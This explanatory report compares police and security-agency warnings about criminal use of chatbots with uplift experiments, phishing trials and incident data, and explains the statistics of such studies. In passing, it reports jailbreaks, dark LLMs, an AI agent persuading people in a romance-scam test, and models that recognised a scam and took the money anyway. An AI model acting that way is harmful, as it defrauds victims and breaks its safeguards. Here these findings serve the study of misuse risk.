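# Police Warnings about Criminal Use of Chatbots, Compared with Uplift Experiments and Incident Data

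## What do threat assessments, uplift studies and incident records each measure?

Large language models are AI programs trained on enormous amounts of text to write, translate, summarise and answer questions. A chatbot such as ChatGPT lets people use one of these models through a chat window. Since 2023 police and security agencies, Europol among the first, have warned that these abilities would help people commit fraud, break into computers, plan violent attacks, work with dangerous biology, produce child abuse imagery and spread propaganda. Researchers have meanwhile run experiments on how much a model adds to what a person can already do, and victims, courts and AI companies have begun to document actual cases. The warnings, experiments and cases often seem to contradict one another. Some of these contradictions are real, but many arise because people compare measurements of different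 things.

Most companies that sell access to a model give it safeguards, meaning training and filters meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past them. Open-weight models are harder to safeguard. Their developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download a copy, alter it and run it without a company monitoring its use. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months. Safeguards on a closed model may therefore delay misuse more than they prevent it.

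### Capability, uplift, use and harm

The sentence "chatbots help criminals" can make at least four claims:

- **Capability:** a model can produce help with a crime.
- **Uplift:** the help gets people further than they would have got without the model.
- **Use:** criminals actually turn to the model.
- **Harm:** victims suffer as a result.

None of these guarantees the next. A model might write a flawless scam email that fools no more people than the template a fraudster already has, though the fraudster might still use the model to save typing. A model that would greatly help some kind of attacker might do no damage for years because no such attacker tries it.

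Even within one experiment, a model can show expert-level capability without a confirmed uplift over internet search. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had non-experts draft plans for invented chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased model and others used ordinary internet search, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instruction in all four domains, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over internet search only in the radiological domain.

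A threat assessment is an agency's published judgement of which criminal dangers exist or are coming. It draws on casework and expert opinion, and can address all four claims. But casework shows only some of the use and some of the harm, and the rest of the assessment is informed guessing about the future.

A response test checks whether a model answers harmful requests, with no human attempting the task and no control group. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran a response test on fraud with more than 20,000 evaluations across 14 models. Such tests measure only capability, as does most red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, complain that these exercises end as soon as the harmful text appears, and that reports on them rarely include what a motivated person could have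 done with a search engine.

In an uplift study, researchers give one group of people a model, withhold it from a control group, and compare how well the two groups perform. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial that UK AISI commissioned, 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to commit a crime, so participants in these studies work on a safer substitute task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that success on a substitute task does not always predict success at the crime itself.

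Incident data are records of actual misuse, such as victim complaints, court cases and AI companies' reports on banned accounts. They involve real criminals and victims but have no control group, so a court file may prove that a fraudster used a chatbot but not show whether he would have managed without it. They also cover only the cases that somebody noticed and recorded. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

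| | Capability | Uplift | Use | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | Expert opinion | Expert opinion | Some, through casework | Some, through casework |
| Response test | Direct measurement | None | None | None |
| Uplift study | Partial, through participants' results | Direct measurement, usually on a stand-in task | None | None |
| Incident data | Case by case | None without a comparison | Known cases | Known cases |

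### Two ways to calculate uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a language model than similar people do without it. What people achieve without the model, usually with ordinary internet access, is the baseline. If a task has a clear pass or fail, there are two obvious ways to put a number on the comparison:

- Uplift as a difference = success rate with the model − success rate without it
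- Uplift as a ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

These can give very different impressions of the same result. In an invented example, criminals try 1,000 times to break into a well-defended computer network and 1,000 times to scam someone with a fake invoice.

| Invented crime | Successes without the model | Successes with the model | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes |
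|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.4 percentage points | 4 |
| Scam | 100 in 1,000 | 150 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 5 percentage points | 50 |

The headline "AI makes hackers five times more successful" would be true of the break-in, even though 995 of the 1,000 attempts would still fail. The model multiplies the scam's success rate by much less, but it produces more than twelve times as many extra successes there.

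Vaccaro and colleagues nonetheless prefer the ratio. It has no units, so researchers can compare a test scored in percentages with one scored in items per minute, and readers without training can understand "five times". When nobody succeeds without the model, the calculation divides by zero, and they treat the resulting infinity as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

That flag is sensible in principle but unreliable in a small trial. Suppose one in twenty novices (participants with little or no training in the task) could do the job unaided. A control group of ten novices would record no successes about 60 per cent of the time, and a single success in the other group would then make the ratio infinite. It is safest to report both success rates and let readers calculate the ratio themselves.

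The word "uplift" presumes that the model helps. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "human uplift study" a misnomer, since some studies find no improvement from access to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the neutral "treatment effect" and notes that OpenAI has also used "uplift" to mean the improvement of one model version over another. The effect of AI access can even be negative, for example when people lose time to wrong or long-winded answers.

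Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend that researchers test the model alone on the same task. If it does as well alone as it does with a person, the person is only passing messages along. That matters for forecasts, because a criminal could then give the model the whole task.

### From uplift to harm

A success rate is still some distance from a victim. The remaining distance takes a little arithmetic:

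**Extra harm = (attempts × change in success rate × damage per success) + harm from attempts that nobody would otherwise have made**

Here "attempts" means those that criminals would have made anyway. If each success in the invented scam causes $1,000 of damage, a rise of five percentage points in the success rate over 1,000 attempts adds 50 successes and $50,000 of damage. If the model also makes scam messages so easy to write that fraudsters send 2,000 instead of 1,000, the additional 1,000 attempts succeed 15 per cent of the time and add another $150,000. Three quarters of the extra harm then comes from volume, which an experiment that gave every participant one scam to write would not measure.

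Damage per success can change the ranking again. If each break-in costs $10 million, its four extra successes add $40 million in damage, far more than the scam does. When a single success would be catastrophic, even a small difference on a tiny baseline can still matter, so it is important to know how many people are trying.

The formula makes the simplifying assumption that damage per success is constant, but a model might also let criminals go after richer victims. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) lets damage vary. It splits the risk from hacking into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. It also distinguishes "efficacy uplift" (a better chance of success) from "volume uplift" (more attacks) and "target uplift" (larger or better-defended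 victims). Across its nine scenarios, no single factor accounted for most of the added risk.

Those results rest on estimates by nine human experts, who worked on one scenario, and by language models playing experts, and the researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, than about probabilities of success. Part of the reason may be that a probability cannot exceed one, while a head count has no fixed upper limit. Still, an uplift experiment usually measures only the change in success rate, so the quantities the experts disagreed about most have to be guessed.

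### How to read a trial

People who choose to use a chatbot may be keener or more skilled than people who do not, so simply comparing the two groups proves little about the chatbot's effect. Researchers therefore assign the model at random, which tends to spread keenness and skill evenly across both groups. The control group, which does not get the model, provides the baseline.

Choosing that baseline is hard. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, control groups commonly keep basic internet access, but designers have a lot of latitude and may struggle to reproduce the resources a real offender would have. Participants in the control group can also cheat by consulting a commercial chatbot at home, which raises the baseline and makes the model under test look less useful than it is.

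A small experiment illustrates the statistical terms. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab, where people handle biological or chemical material. Five could use a ChatGPT model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. On a harmless practice task, three of the five with the model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. The ratio of the success rates is three and the difference is 40 percentage points, both of which seem large.

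The gap could easily be luck. If the model made no difference, the same four people would have succeeded in either group. Randomly dividing the ten people into two groups of five would then split those four three to one, or more unevenly, with a probability of about 0.52. This is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the model had no effect. By convention, many researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05.

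People often misread a p-value as the probability that the model has no effect. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to such mistakes, lists this reading as an error. Gupta and colleagues describe an early RAND exercise on planning biological attacks that compared 15 teams with and without a language model and produced a p-value of 0.64. This does not mean there was a 64 per cent chance that the models had no effect.

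A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. The method used to build a 95 per cent interval would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For the first attempts at Los Alamos, one common method gives a 95 per cent interval from roughly −16 to +73 percentage points, so the model might have been anything from a mild hindrance to an enormous help.

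Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Even if the model raised the success rate from 20 to 60 per cent, a trial with five people in each group would reach significance only about one time in seven. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that their pilot lacked the power to produce a significant result.

Larger trials have the same problem with smaller effects. Among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the people who ran them, the median had 110 participants. A study of that size, split evenly into two groups, would miss a true rise from 10 to 20 per cent more often than it would detect one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise in the invented break-in example, from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 people in each group. The largest of the 16 studies had just under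 5,000 in all.

So "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference". According to *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, the phrase can describe a true absence of effect, a real effect that the study was too small to detect, or an ambiguous result. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, adds that an ordinary p-value can provide evidence against the idea of no effect, but not for it. The same caution applies to the three domains where Gupta and colleagues did not confirm uplift.

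Methodologists disagree about whether to guard more against false positives or missed effects. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a strict significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false discoveries can easily accumulate in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues keep 0.05 and ask for at least 95 per cent power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Their approach is better for studying misuse, because at a fixed sample size a stricter threshold makes it easier for a company to report that it found no significant uplift.

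Equivalence testing is a proper way to argue that a model adds nothing that matters. Researchers state in advance how large a difference would worry them, then check whether the data rule out a difference that large. If that threshold were ten percentage points, the Los Alamos interval would fail the test by a wide margin, because its upper end is 73.

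## What did police and security agencies predict about chatbots?

Europol, the European Union's law enforcement agency, supports the police forces of the 27 member states with intelligence and analysis. On 27 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, it published one of the first official warnings about criminal use of chatbots, the 14-page *ChatGPT* (2023). The Council of the European Union sent the text to national delegations that May. Much of what police bodies have since written about chatbots and crime develops claims made in that paper.

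Europol's Innovation Lab, which monitors new technology for the police, held workshops with in-house specialists in cybercrime, organised crime, counterterrorism, operational analysis and information technology. The specialists tested criminal uses of ChatGPT, which then ran on the GPT-3.5 model. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which it described as less likely to answer harmful requests. When Europol repeated the tests on GPT-4, all the criminal uses still worked, and some of the answers were more advanced.

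Europol tested the chatbot's responses without a comparison group. It did not publish how many uses it tried or how it decided that one "worked", and it gave no probabilities or dates. Police officers may know more, because Europol wrote a longer version for them alone. Riehle, in *The Impact of ChatGPT on Law Enforcement*, calls the public version a "Tech Watch Flash Report", which fits a quick look at a new product.

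### Seven claims from 2023

Seven of the claims are specific enough to compare with later evidence:

1. Fraudsters can use a chatbot to write phishing messages, which trick people into giving up money or passwords, "faster, much more authentically, and at significantly increased scale". They need only a basic grasp of English.
2. People with little or no knowledge of programming can get a chatbot to write malicious code.
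3. Someone who knows nothing about a type of crime, from burglary to child sexual abuse, can learn about it much faster.
4. Chatbots can help people gather information that supports terrorism, for instance about financing or anonymous file sharing.
5. Chatbots are ideal for propaganda and disinformation, because they produce authentic-sounding text quickly and in bulk.
6. Systems that combine a chatbot with synthetic media could produce convincing deepfakes (fake images or recordings of real people) and open up new kinds of abuse.
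7. "Dark LLMs", language models offered to criminals without safeguards, may become "a key criminal business model of the future".

Europol presented deepfakes and dark LLMs as future possibilities, and the other misuses as things ChatGPT could already help with. But words such as "faster" and "easier" also imply a comparison with crime before chatbots, for which Europol had little evidence. It assumed that poor spelling and grammar had been giving many phishing scams away, so fluent text would fool more people. That is plausible, but Europol cited no figures on how many people had avoided scams by noticing such mistakes.

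Europol conceded that everything ChatGPT told users about crime was already freely available on the internet. Europol thought ChatGPT's advantage was that a person could ask follow-up questions and get specific steps instead of sorting through search results, but the workshops did not measure this.

Europol wrote that malicious actors had quickly used ChatGPT to create malware, but its example was a demonstration by researchers at the security company Check Point. The demonstration is evidence that ChatGPT could help create malware, but not that criminals had used it to do so.

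Europol also suggested that some readers might find propaganda more credible if a machine had written it, because machines seem objective. Phishing, by contrast, requires the victim to believe that a bank or a colleague wrote the message. Both effects could be real, in different readers, but Europol supported its claim about propaganda with a magazine article rather than a test of readers.

Europol qualified its warnings. It noted that ChatGPT often gave plausible but wrong answers, struggled with advanced analysis, and was trained mostly on data from up to September 2021. The malicious tools ChatGPT could write were "only basic", and no working version of the best-known jailbreak existed when the report was written. Europol included fewer caveats towards the end of the report, where it concluded that it would become "easier than ever" to commit crimes with no prior knowledge.

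The public text of Europol's report does not discuss biological or chemical weapons, so it contains no prediction to check against the several uplift studies that researchers have since done on them. The report mentions child abuse only as a crime that a chatbot could explain or facilitate. It did not predict AI-generated child abuse imagery, which became one of Europol's main warnings about AI within two years.

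### From "could" to "already"

Europol's *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025), a broad survey published every four years, draws on intelligence from thousands of investigations a year. That is a far better basis for statements about real criminals than a set of workshops. The assessment is also more certain in tone, stating that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, sound or video, had "drastically reduced the barriers to entry for digital crimes". The malicious tools had been basic in 2023, but according to the assessment criminals could now create "sophisticated malware".

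Europol's passage on AI, however, contains no figures and describes no investigation, so a reader cannot tell which sentences summarise police files and which express a general expectation. Its boldest claim is that fully autonomous AI "could pave the way for entirely AI-controlled criminal networks". *Europol Warns Criminal Networks Are Embracing AI* (Jackson, 2025) reported this as speculation, which is accurate, since Europol gave no date and described no intermediate step that an investigator could look for.

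Europol also assesses internet crime every year. The 2025 assessment, *Steal, deal and repeat*, is mainly about the trade in stolen data, and language models are a secondary topic. According to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law, Europol wrote that social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access, information or money) becomes more effective as language models spread, because criminals can target their messages better and automate more of the work. Europol had predicted this for phishing in 2023 and now described it as happening. This is a claim about uplift, but Europol again had no comparison group. According to Piracy Monitor, the assessment drew on Europol-supported cases, interviews with operational staff and contributions from advisory groups.

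*The evolving threat landscape* (2026), Europol's next internet crime assessment, treats the dark LLMs that were a possibility in 2023 as already existing. It says the dark web "remains an important hub" for malicious language models, citing a report by Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks. It also cites "industry intelligence" that fraudsters frequently rely on ordinary public models with a jailbreak. If so, they have less reason to pay for a criminal model.

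The wording on agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out a series of steps on their own, varies even within the document:

- In the chapter on fraud, agentic AI "remains a developing driver for crime".
- In that chapter's summary, criminals' use of it to automate parts of their work is "set to raise the threat" from online fraud to unprecedented levels.
- In the closing outlook, criminals "have already begun" to use systems that can run entire criminal operations with little or no human involvement.

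These are three different claims, and quoting only the last would give a much more alarming picture than quoting only the first. Europol described no case that supported the last claim.

Europol wrote in both its 2025 and 2026 assessments that the accessibility of AI tools "has multiplied the volume of CSAM [child sexual abuse material] available online", but neither assessment includes a figure for the increase. The 2026 assessment does describe real investigations, including a Danish-led case against a subscription service for AI-generated material, in which police identified 273 suspects.

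Europol gave figures for some types of crime, but no comparable number for frauds or break-ins that involved AI. It observed more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 (ransomware is software that locks or steals data so that criminals can demand payment), and it cited a rise of about 70 per cent in reports of financial sexual extortion of children. It described its data as primarily qualitative.

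The FBI is both a police force and the United States' domestic intelligence service. Its notices advise the public and are narrower than Europol's assessments. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), dated 3 December, lists 17 ways to use AI in fraud. The introduction describes these as examples of how criminals "may use" the technology, but the list is in the present tense, stating that criminals use it to translate messages, invent social media profiles and clone a relative's voice. The notice gives no cases or frequencies, so readers can't tell a common trick from one that an agent saw once. Only five of the 17 examples concern text. The other 12 involve pictures, voices or video, for which a fraudster may not need a chatbot.

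In July 2026 the FBI updated an April 2025 notice about scammers who pose as staff of its Internet Crime Complaint Center. Some now spread AI-generated videos in which a senior FBI leader directs victims to a fake complaints website. This description of a particular scheme is much firmer than a forecast, which neither notice contains. The FBI also warned that AI-generated content is now often difficult to identify, though it still advised people to look for distorted hands.

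Interpol has also treated AI-assisted crime as already happening. The Austrian newspaper article *Afrikanische Cyberkriminelle nehmen Europa ins Visier* (Heute, 2026) presented Interpol's 2026 report as evidence of how closely AI is already connected with cyberattacks.

### Likelihoods and deadlines

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and is not a police body. It advises the government, businesses and the public on computer security. Its analysts combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. They use a fixed vocabulary in which terms such as "likely" and "almost certainly" each stand for a range of probabilities.

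On 24 January 2024 the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. It judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mostly by improving methods that attackers already used. More advanced uses were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". The NCSC also broke its expectations down by type of attacker and stage of attack. Its grades run from minimal through moderate to plain "uplift" and then significant uplift:

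| Stage of attack | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies that sell to states, organised crime groups | Less-skilled criminals, hackers for hire and activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing, social engineering and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and other attack tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
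| Moving through the network after the break-in | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Extracting data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC's grades are far more useful than a general statement that AI helps hackers. They imply, for example, that a chatbot would make a beginner better at tricking an employee but no better at moving through the company's network afterwards. However, the grades are expert estimates of uplift. The NCSC ran no trial and attached no numbers to them.

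The NCSC's table and text also conflict on who would benefit from the uplift in malware and attack tools. The text says that any limited uplift would "highly likely" go only to attackers who were already capable, but the table lists a moderate uplift in tools for beginners and a minimal one for organised crime groups. Beginners' low starting point may explain part of the difference, since they can improve a lot and still be harmless. But anyone checking the NCSC's prediction about unskilled hackers has to choose which version to use.

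The forecast also assumed no major breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning AI advanced enough to change society, so a breakthrough would make the forecast inapplicable rather than wrong. The NCSC was right to state this assumption openly and to name in advance a sign that attackers had succeeded in using AI. It said that more numerous, complex and damaging operations "will indicate that threat actors have been able to effectively harness AI". This is a poor sign, however, because attacks could also increase if more people take up crime or more companies put badly protected systems online.

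The second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, followed on 7 May 2025. In 2024 the NCSC had expected the search for software flaws to go on relying on human expertise in the near term. Now it expected AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of flaws to be the most significant development. It made several dated judgements:

- AI would almost certainly shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first exploitation, which had already shrunk to days.
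- Criminal use of AI was highly likely to increase by 2027.
- If defences lagged or did not change, there was a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027.
- Fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks were unlikely to 2027, and skilled people would have to stay involved.

The NCSC's judgement that full automation was unlikely by 2027 is especially valuable because warnings rarely state what will probably not happen. Only weeks earlier, Europol had raised the related possibility of AI-controlled criminal networks without giving a date. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since something unlikely by 2027 can still happen later. The NCSC also qualified its forecast by saying that technical surprise was likely.

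A year later, the British agency and its counterparts in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) issued a statement that gave no likelihoods and no clear time limit (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). These agencies are not police forces either. The American signatories came from the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, and CISA, a civilian cyber defence agency. On 22 June the agencies wrote that frontier models, the most capable ones available, would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

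CyberScoop, a news site on computer security, understood this to mean that the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Fable 5 would become widely available within the year. It also noted that the agencies did not specifically cite secret sources for their conclusion. CyberScoop's version is easier to check than the agencies' "months", which sets no deadline. According to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026), the agencies added that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months. If that is right, the NCSC's forecast of May 2025 may already have been out of date.

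### How many of the statements are forecasts?

An observation is a statement that something is happening or has happened. It can already be wrong when an agency makes it, but outsiders need data to check. A possibility is a statement that something could or may happen, and almost nothing can refute it. A forecast is a statement about what will happen or how likely it is. It also needs a deadline and a recognisable outcome to be properly testable.

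| Statement | Agency | Kind | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots can make phishing faster, more convincing and more plentiful | Europol, 2023 | Possibility | None |
| Dark LLMs may become a key criminal business | Europol, 2023 | Possibility | None |
| Later models will improve on the criminal help already available | Europol, 2023 | Forecast | None |
| Generative AI has lowered the barriers to digital crime | Europol, 2025 | Observation | Not applicable |
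| Autonomous AI could lead to AI-controlled criminal networks | Europol, 2025 | Possibility | None |
| Criminals have begun to automate entire operations | Europol, 2026 | Observation | Not applicable |
| Agentic AI will raise online fraud to unprecedented levels | Europol, 2026 | Forecast | None |
| Criminals use generative AI to commit fraud on a larger scale | FBI, 2024 | Observation | Not applicable |
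| Scammers use AI videos of an FBI leader | FBI, 2026 | Observation | Not applicable |
| AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks | NCSC, 2024 | Forecast: almost certain | January 2026 |
| Attackers will achieve more advanced uses of AI | NCSC, 2024 | Forecast: unlikely | Before 2025 |
| AI will shorten the time from disclosure of a flaw to exploitation | NCSC, 2025 | Forecast: almost certain | 2027 |
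| Attackers will have fully automated advanced attacks | NCSC, 2025 | Forecast: unlikely | 2027 |
| Frontier models will transform attack and defence | Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026 | Forecast | "Months" |

Half of these 14 statements are forecasts, but that share overstates how often the agencies made forecasts. The table omits, for instance, the 17 examples in the FBI's 2024 notice, all of which would count as observations. Only four of the seven forecasts, all from the NCSC, have a usable deadline. None of the police statements, including Europol's seven claims from 2023, has a stated likelihood or a deadline.

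Even the NCSC's four forecasts are not equally easy to check. A rise in cyberattacks would fit the first whether or not AI caused it. Two others depend on what counts as "advanced", which the NCSC did not define precisely. "To 2027" could mean the start or end of that year. An "unlikely" event can happen without proving the forecaster wrong, so judging the forecaster fairly takes many such forecasts.

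The NCSC's forecast about software flaws is the easiest to prove wrong. Analysts can record when a company discloses a flaw and when the first attack on it appears, then compare the gap from year to year. Because the NCSC said "almost certainly", it would struggle to defend the forecast if the gap had grown by 2027.

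## Did chatbots make fraud and phishing more effective?

Europol wrote in 2023 that chatbots would let fraudsters write phishing messages faster, more authentically and on a larger scale. A chatbot can provide some of these advantages without the others. For example, one that writes no better than a fraudster may still let him send far more messages.

How persuasive a model seems depends on what researchers compare it with. Its messages can easily beat recycled spam and still only match a skilled writer's, and most real fraudsters probably write at a level between the two.

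Automated phishing is also older than chatbots. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites a 2018 paper by Seymour and Tully, whose software picked out promising targets and wrote to them about topics from their social media posts. Between 30 and 66 per cent of people clicked, nearly triple the rate for traditional attacks.

### Phishing emails

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested it on 101 people, whom they recruited through universities and told to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly divided the participants into four groups and counted how many clicked a link:

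- **Adapted spam:** 12 per cent
- **An email by human experts:** 54 per cent
- **AI emails:** 54 per cent
- **AI emails that a person checked and could edit:** 56 per cent

The researchers concluded that the AI performed on par with human experts, but with only about 25 people in each group, the comparison is imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the AI and the experts runs from roughly −28 to +27 percentage points, so the AI could have been much worse or much better. Its lead over spam is too large to attribute to chance, with an interval from about 20 to 65 points.

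The cause of that lead is less clear. The AI emails drew on research into each recipient, while the spam mentioned only a research seminar. The experts wrote a single email about research jobs and sent it to everyone in their group. It didn't mention any recipient's own work, yet it did as well as the AI emails. A well-chosen offer evidently works better than spam, but the trial can't show how much a fraudster gains by having a model write the offer.

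*SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-generated phishing, cites an industry report in which "AI-enabled phishing operations" reached click rates of up to 54 per cent, against roughly 12 per cent for traditional campaigns. Those figures may be this trial's two headline numbers, in which case the report presents a result from 101 volunteers as a finding about real criminals.

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reported a much larger comparison with a less dramatic result. The researchers worked with the security team of a university that regularly sends its staff simulated phishing emails. GPT-4 and a communications professional followed the same instructions to write three emails each: a request from a supervisor, an offer of glasses for a coming solar eclipse, and a job offer. The researchers lightly edited the professional's drafts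 to match GPT-4's in subject, urgency and personal detail. Each of 9,129 employees received one of the six emails, all of which seemed to come from inside the university.

About 12.2 per cent of recipients clicked in GPT-4's emails, and 5.4 per cent went on to enter data. For the professional's emails, the figures were 10.9 and 4.8 per cent. Bethany and colleagues report the overall difference in clicks as statistically significant, but an ordinary two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.07. GPT-4 had a clear lead only with the eclipse email, at 10.3 per cent to the professional's 6.7 per cent.

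The email's topic affected clicks far more than its author did. About 21.5 per cent of people clicked in the supervisor's request and fewer than 5 per cent in the job offer, with little difference between the human and GPT-4 versions. This counts against Europol's assumption that clumsy language was what gave phishing away. Some of the 34 employees who entered data and then answered a questionnaire had looked for typing errors, so clean text may have helped to fool them. But respondents gave an average of 4.77 on a five-point scale to the statement that the internal address had influenced their trust, and a chatbot doesn't give a fraudster control of a colleague's email account.

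In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, a follow-up to the 2024 trial, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people (11 per cent) clicked a link. The researchers describe them as "compromised", but the study measured only clicks. It had no control group, so it gives no uplift figure.

The similarity between that 11 per cent and the 12 per cent for spam in the earlier trial does not show that AI adds nothing, because both the people and the emails were different. The older volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails and received up to three within a few days, which may have made them cautious. The result does show that commercial chatbots can write phishing emails that some older people will click on.

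Two studies measured people's impressions rather than clicks in real inboxes. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group rated AI emails based on public social media data and another rated phishing emails from an archive. The AI emails scored higher on average for realism (4.17 against 3.77), and people found them less suspicious when they seemed more personal. The comparison was again with ordinary phishing, not with emails from a skilled human who had the same information. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) describes a survey that compared AI messages with four levels of workplace detail. The survey can help explain which details make a message convincing, but not whether a model uses them better than a person would.

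The studies that compared chatbots with humans on phishing click rates used GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old models. Current models may well be more persuasive, but these studies don't show by how much.

### Scams that depend on a relationship

Unlike a phishing email, which has to work only once, romance-baiting requires a scammer to befriend someone over weeks or months before steering them towards a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could do the befriending. For seven days, 22 people exchanged platonic WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a person with six hours' training, and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

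On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten participants (46 per cent) and the humans persuaded four (18 per cent). Participants also reported trusting the AI more (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages, and one called the conversation "almost addictive".

The result for trust is stronger than the result for the app. Because the same 22 people received both requests, the p-value for the app could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.18, depending on how many agreed to both. The human partners also recommended a puzzle app while the AI recommended a productivity tool, so some participants may simply have preferred one of the products.

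The human partners were university workers who, as Gressel and colleagues point out, lacked months of practice and the desperation of people forced to run scams. They may still be a fair stand-in for new recruits, since scam operations train inexperienced people to follow scripts. A more serious limitation is that the participants had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, while a real target can stop replying. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

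In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), each of ten models played both scammer and victim. The scammer offered a free item and asked the buyer to pay for delivery in advance. The buyer had one of four personalities, ranging from credulous to guarded, and paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61 per cent). Eight of the ten models played the scammer in almost every conversation without a jailbreak, and in 133 conversations the model recognised the scam but took the money anyway.

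This response test used a simulated victim, so the 61 per cent is not an estimate of how many people would pay. A model may be easier or harder to fool than a person. The experiment is better evidence that safeguards often fail to stop a model from running a simple scam from start to finish.

### Cheaper messages, and more of them

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what a phisher could earn. They mainly assumed that each successful fraud brings in $136 and that, in the middle scenario, 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to a successful fraud. They took the percentage from legitimate marketing because they found no credible figure for phishing. The expected income per email is the click rate multiplied by these two numbers. The last column subtracts running costs and what the phisher could have earned in an ordinary job in Russia.

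| Type of email | Expected income per email | Human time per email | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | $0.37 | 15 minutes | −$4.00 |
| Human expert | $1.73 | 30 minutes | −$2.00 |
| AI | $1.72 | 1 minute | $94.80 |
| AI with human checks | $1.79 | 4 minutes 24 seconds | $36.50 |

The AI's email brings in almost exactly the same amount as the expert's, so in this model the AI's only advantage is that it saves time.

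The model assumes that the human expert spends 30 minutes on every email, but in the trial about 24 people received the same one. Dividing the 30 minutes among them gives 75 seconds each and raises the expert's profit to about $77 an hour. Heiding and colleagues reply, in effect, that one email would not suit a larger and more varied audience. That is reasonable, but it means the saving from AI depends on how much tailoring the targets require. The estimate also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money. The AI system costs about $16,000 to develop, so in the middle scenario a phisher would have to target about 10,000 people to break even.

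Interviews provide better evidence of what real scammers do. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 former scam workers, most of them trafficking survivors who had been forced to take part. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to polish their messages, draft replies and write to victims in languages such as Arabic and Spanish. The researchers found interviewees through charities and personal contacts, so the sample is not random, but 34 unanimous reports are still strong evidence that the practice was common.

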